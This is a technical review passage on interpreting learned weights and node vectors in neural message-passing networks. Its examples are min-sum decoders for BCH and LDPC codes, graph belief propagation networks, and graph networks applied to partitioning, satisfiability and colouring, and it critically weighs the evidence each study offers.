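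Two checks that each contain only the bits A and B show the effect of cycles. The edges form a cycle of length four, from A through one check to B and back through the other. Both checks require A and B to be equal, so if $l_v$ is 1 for each bit, the correct total for A is 2. But A receives B's evidence from both checks and ends the first round with 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A check with only one other bit involves no approximation, so the cycle causes the whole error. Weights of 0.5 would give the correct total. In the second round, the messages also carry A's own evidence back to it, so the weight that gives 2 falls to 1/3.

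### Cycles, node degrees and the channel

Ankireddy and Kim (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Min-Sum Decoders*, compared learned weights with the number of length-four cycles through each node. In the BCH(63,36) code, nodes on more of these cycles had lower average weights. They call these bit nodes in the text but check nodes in the figure's caption. They also compared three codes of the same length on two channels. One channel adds only random noise, and the other, called ETU, is a standard model of mobile reception with many delayed echoes.

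| Code | Length-four cycles | Average weight, random noise | Average weight, ETU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCH(63,30) | 10,122 | 0.2632 | 0.3134 |
| BCH(63,36) | 5,909 | 0.2987 | 0.3512 |
| BCH(63,57) | 1,800 | 0.3990 | 0.5712 |

The average weight falls as the number of cycles grows, but much less than the inverse proportionality Ankireddy and Kim describe would imply. From the last row to the first, the number of cycles grows 5.6-fold while the average weight falls by only a third on the first channel and 45% on the second.

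With the same graph, the weights are 18% to 43% higher on ETU than on the random-noise channel, and Ankireddy and Kim conclude that the decoder also learns to correct for the channel. The differences between individual weights also matter more on ETU. A decoder with only two weights needed up to 1.8 decibels more signal than the fully weighted one on ETU, but up to 0.3 decibels more on the random-noise channel. So on the simpler random-noise channel, adjusting each weight to its place in the graph gains little over shrinking all messages about equally.

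In much longer codes, the weights also vary with simpler features of the graph. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-Network-Optimized Degree-Specific Weights for LDPC MinSum Decoding*, trained about 16,000 weights per round for a code of 3,096 bits. The average weight was smaller for checks that contain more bits and for bits that belong to more checks. The average changed most in the first few rounds.

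Wang and colleagues then tested whether these features were enough. They trained a decoder with one weight for each size of check and one for each number of checks per bit, a total of 15 per round. It had the same error rate as the decoder with 16,000. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that a decoder can perform as well without the other variation in the weights. But they trained the small decoder from scratch, so the result doesn't prove that the large one used only these features.

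### Why the correlations leave the cause open

A node with more edges usually lies on more cycles, and the min-sum approximation is also worse at larger checks. A correlation between the weights and either the number of cycles or the size of the checks therefore doesn't show whether the weights mainly correct for cycles or for the approximation. The channel and the round also change the strength of the messages, which changes the correction that the approximation needs.

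The three BCH codes help to separate the two explanations. BCH(63,57) is a Hamming code, and each of its checks contains 32 bits. The cycle counts of the other two codes imply an average of at most about 21 bits per check. If the weights mainly corrected the approximation, one would expect BCH(63,57) to have the smallest weights, but it has the largest. This favours the explanation based on cycles, although the codes also differ in their number of checks: BCH(63,57) has 6, and the other two have 33 and 27.

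Learned weights also improve decoders that use full belief propagation, where there is no approximation to correct. On a graph without cycles, weights could not improve belief propagation. Nachmani and colleagues found that for BCH(63,36), learned weights reduced the signal power needed for a given error rate by up to 1.5 decibels, or about 30%. When they described the same code by a different set of checks with fewer short cycles, the reduction fell to 1.0 decibel. For BCH(63,45), it fell from 1.3 to 0.6 decibels. Cycles therefore give the weights something to correct, but these experiments measured only errors and did not examine the weights.

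Ankireddy and Kim looked for the mechanism by examining the messages, and found that those arriving at a bit were less correlated with one another under learned weights than in ordinary min-sum decoding. This would happen if the weights reduced the share of evidence that travels round a cycle. But shrinking the checks' messages relative to $l_v$ would have this effect whatever the reason for shrinking them, so the result doesn't explain why training produced these weights.

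Ankireddy and Kim also calculated weights for a single round by treating the incoming messages as independent. These weights did not follow the cycles, and on ETU the decoder that used them needed over 1 decibel more signal than the trained one. They justify assuming independence on the grounds that there is only one round. But a length-four cycle delivers the same evidence twice even in the first round, as the example with A and B shows. The calculation therefore omits an effect that training can correct, although its assumption that the messages follow a bell-shaped distribution may also be wrong for this channel.

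In *Neural Window Decoding of Spatially Coupled LDPC Codes*, Yun, Kwak and colleagues (2024) came close to changing one thing and retraining, which helps isolate a cause. Their decoder works through a 20,000-bit code in overlapping windows, each of which inherits results from the previous one. They trained one set of weights without inherited results and another on windows that followed a decoding failure, where the inherited values are often wrong. The second set had lower weights in every round at the first position, where much of the inherited information enters, and several higher weights further along. The graph inside the window had the same cycles and node degrees in both cases, so these can't explain the difference. The two training runs differed in some other settings, but the change is consistent with low weights reducing the influence of unreliable messages.

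A message with a low weight can still be important. To save computation, Yun and colleagues skipped some of the checks' updates and reused the messages from the previous round. Skipping the 25 updates with the smallest weights raised the required signal from 2.10 to 2.38 decibels. They then trained a separate number for each update to measure how well the old message can replace the new one. When they used these numbers to choose which 25 updates to skip, the required signal was only 2.18 decibels. An unreliable message may have a small weight but still help, while a message with a large weight may hardly change between rounds. Ranking by weight size did work in He and colleagues' Bellman-Ford network, which they trained with a sparsity penalty.

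### Learned affinities between classes

In some practical networks, the weights represent properties of the data. *Graph Belief Propagation Networks* (Jia, Baykal and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that predicts a class for each node, such as the research field of a paper in a citation graph. A small ordinary network first turns each node's features into class probabilities, and a few rounds of belief propagation then adjust them using the node's neighbours. All edges share one learned matrix $H$, whose entry $H_{ab}$ is large if classes $a$ and $b$ often occur at the two ends of an edge.

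To check whether $H$ can be taken at face value, Jia and colleagues generated classes on a 51-by-51 grid from a known matrix and trained the network on 30% of the nodes. These are the entries for one experiment with three classes:

| Pair of classes | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
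| 1 and 2 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The learned matrix has the right pattern, and Jia and colleagues describe the differences as minor. Some of them might not be errors, because the data don't determine every entry. Nearly all nodes in a grid have the same number of neighbours, so the network could multiply one class's row and column by a constant and adjust the class probabilities to cancel the effect. Such changes don't affect the ratio $H_{00}H_{11}/H_{01}^2$, which is about 23 for the true matrix and 49 for the learned one. The network therefore considerably overestimates how strongly nodes of classes 0 and 1 tend not to be neighbours.

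Real data have no true matrix to compare with. The learned values were high for neighbouring counties that voted for the same party in the 2016 US election. In a network of sexual contacts, where the classes are genders and most contacts are heterosexual, the values were high for pairs of different genders. Among papers on diabetes, the lowest value was between the adult-onset and juvenile forms, which Jia and colleagues connect to the different age groups affected. These interpretations are plausible, but only the election and sexual contact networks have a clear expected answer.

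The designers built belief propagation into the network, so the matrix can't show that the network learned it. The matrix only shows what the network learned for the part they didn't specify.

### What an untrained network can do

If a network works about as well with random weights as with trained ones, its trained weights can't explain much of its success. *Mean-field theory of graph neural networks in graph partitioning* (Kawamoto, Tsubaki and Obuchi, 2018) compares the two on random graphs with two hidden groups of equal size. Nodes in the same group are more likely to share an edge than nodes in different groups, and the task is to recover the groups from the edges alone. The task gets harder as $\epsilon$, the probability of an edge between groups divided by the probability of an edge within a group, approaches 1.

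The untrained network had 100 layers with random weights, and a standard clustering method divided its final node vectors into two groups. For graphs with eight neighbours per node on average, Kawamoto and colleagues' theory predicts that this works up to $\epsilon \approx 0.33$, and the experiments matched this prediction. No method can do better than chance above $\epsilon = (\sqrt{8}-1)/(\sqrt{8}+1) \approx 0.48$, a limit that belief propagation reaches if it has the right parameters.

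Kawamoto and colleagues then trained a network on 1,000 graphs of 5,000 nodes each. It assigned more nodes correctly than the untrained network, but its accuracy still collapsed near 0.33. Part of the improvement may not come from learned weights, because the trained network also had shortcut connections between layers and a step that standardised its values. Applying the activation function to the untrained network's final vectors before clustering brought its accuracy close to the trained network's.

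Belief propagation for this task fits the same general formula as the network, with a class-affinity matrix in place of the weights. But belief propagation sends separate messages in the two directions of an edge, and the network's architecture doesn't allow this, whatever weights it learns. This limit, more than the learned weights, may explain why the threshold hardly moved.

### Satisfiability and graph colouring

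For harder problems, researchers have mostly studied the node vectors, because the networks have too many weights to read. In Boolean satisfiability, the input is a formula made up of clauses such as "x or not y", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms* (Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota, 2024) studies a simplified version of NeuroSAT, a network trained only on whether each formula is satisfiable. The graph's nodes are the clauses and the literals (each variable and its negation). The network's update functions contain units that multiply each other's outputs, so an input's effect on the output isn't fixed and can't be calculated by multiplying weights alone.

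When the network correctly recognises a formula as satisfiable, the literals' vectors usually form two clusters, and setting one cluster to true and the other to false often satisfies the formula. Hůla and colleagues compare this with semidefinite programming, which replaces each variable with a vector of length 1 and adds another vector to represent "true". A solver moves the vectors to increase a score based on the clauses, then rounds each variable's vector to true or false.

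On several hundred formulas with two literals per clause, they calculated this score from the network's vectors after every round. The score rose from round to round but stopped below the solver's best value. When they started a solver from the network's final vectors, the solver reached that value in most cases. Its largest changes were to the vector for "true", which they had estimated by averaging.

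A rising score is weak evidence that the network carries out this particular algorithm. Once every vector points towards "true" or directly away from it, the score is the number of satisfied clauses. Any method that gradually finds a good solution would tend to raise the score, including one that flips a single variable at a time.

Hůla and colleagues also borrowed a technique from belief propagation. They treated each literal's distance from the average "true" and "false" vectors as a measure of confidence, fixed the most certain variables and ran the network again on the simplified formula. The network solved 80% of satisfiable random formulas with one run, 89.1% with 32 runs from different starting vectors, and 94% with 16 starts and this second pass. On Sudoku puzzles the shares were 17.5%, 47% and 51.5%. The comparison with belief propagation was useful, but the technique should help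 any solver whose confidence is roughly right, so its success is weak evidence that the network carries out belief propagation. Semidefinite programming and belief propagation also compute different intermediate values, so the network can resemble both but can't be carrying out both step by step.

Saying that a network "behaves like" an algorithm is therefore a much weaker claim than saying that it "computes" one. If a network computes Bellman-Ford, its output is fixed on every permitted graph, so a single wrong distance refutes the claim. If it behaves like a semidefinite solver, we can predict only a trend that many other procedures share, and a gap of unknown size doesn't count against the claim. Hůla and colleagues acknowledge that exactly how the network changes its vectors is still unknown.

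Shoham, Rika and Vilenchik (2025), in *From Black Box to Algorithmic Insight*, study a network for graph colouring, where each node must get one of three colours so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. Like NeuroSAT, the network learned only from whether each graph has a solution. To read a colouring from it, they grouped its node vectors into three clusters, but this gave a legal colouring for only about 5% of the colourable graphs.

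They explain the network's behaviour with a quantity called support, which earlier hand-written colouring algorithms also use. For each node, one counts the neighbours in each of the other two colours and takes the smaller number. A node with high support is hard to recolour, because either change would create many conflicts. Shoham and colleagues compared support with the average distance between a node's vector and those of its neighbours, which they interpret as the network's confidence in the colour. They used 100 successful and 100 failed runs:

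| | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between support and distance | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Rank correlation between round and average distance | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Edges in conflict where both nodes have high support and distance | 26% | 38% |

In their account, the network first fixes the colours of high-support nodes and then colours the others to fit. They present this as "a description of the GNN as a white-box textbook algorithm". But the correlation with support is higher when the network fails, so support alone can't explain success. The correlation is also partly built in, because the colours and the distances come from the same vectors. A node surrounded by neighbours from its own cluster will tend to have both low support and a low average distance. Running the same analysis on an untrained network would show how much of the correlation comes from training.

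The successful and failed runs differed most clearly in how the vectors were arranged. Drawn in two dimensions, the vectors formed a triangle with one colour towards each corner in all the successful runs and in none of the failed ones. Shoham and colleagues point out that semidefinite programming for three colours has an optimal solution of the same shape. But the colours come from dividing the vectors into three clusters, so a run with three well-separated clusters is more likely to count as a success. The triangle may therefore describe a successful result without explaining how the network reached it.

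One could test the account by writing it as a program and running it on the same graphs as the network. If the program made the same mistakes as the network on the 95% of graphs where the network finds no legal colouring, that would be much better evidence that the network follows this procedure.
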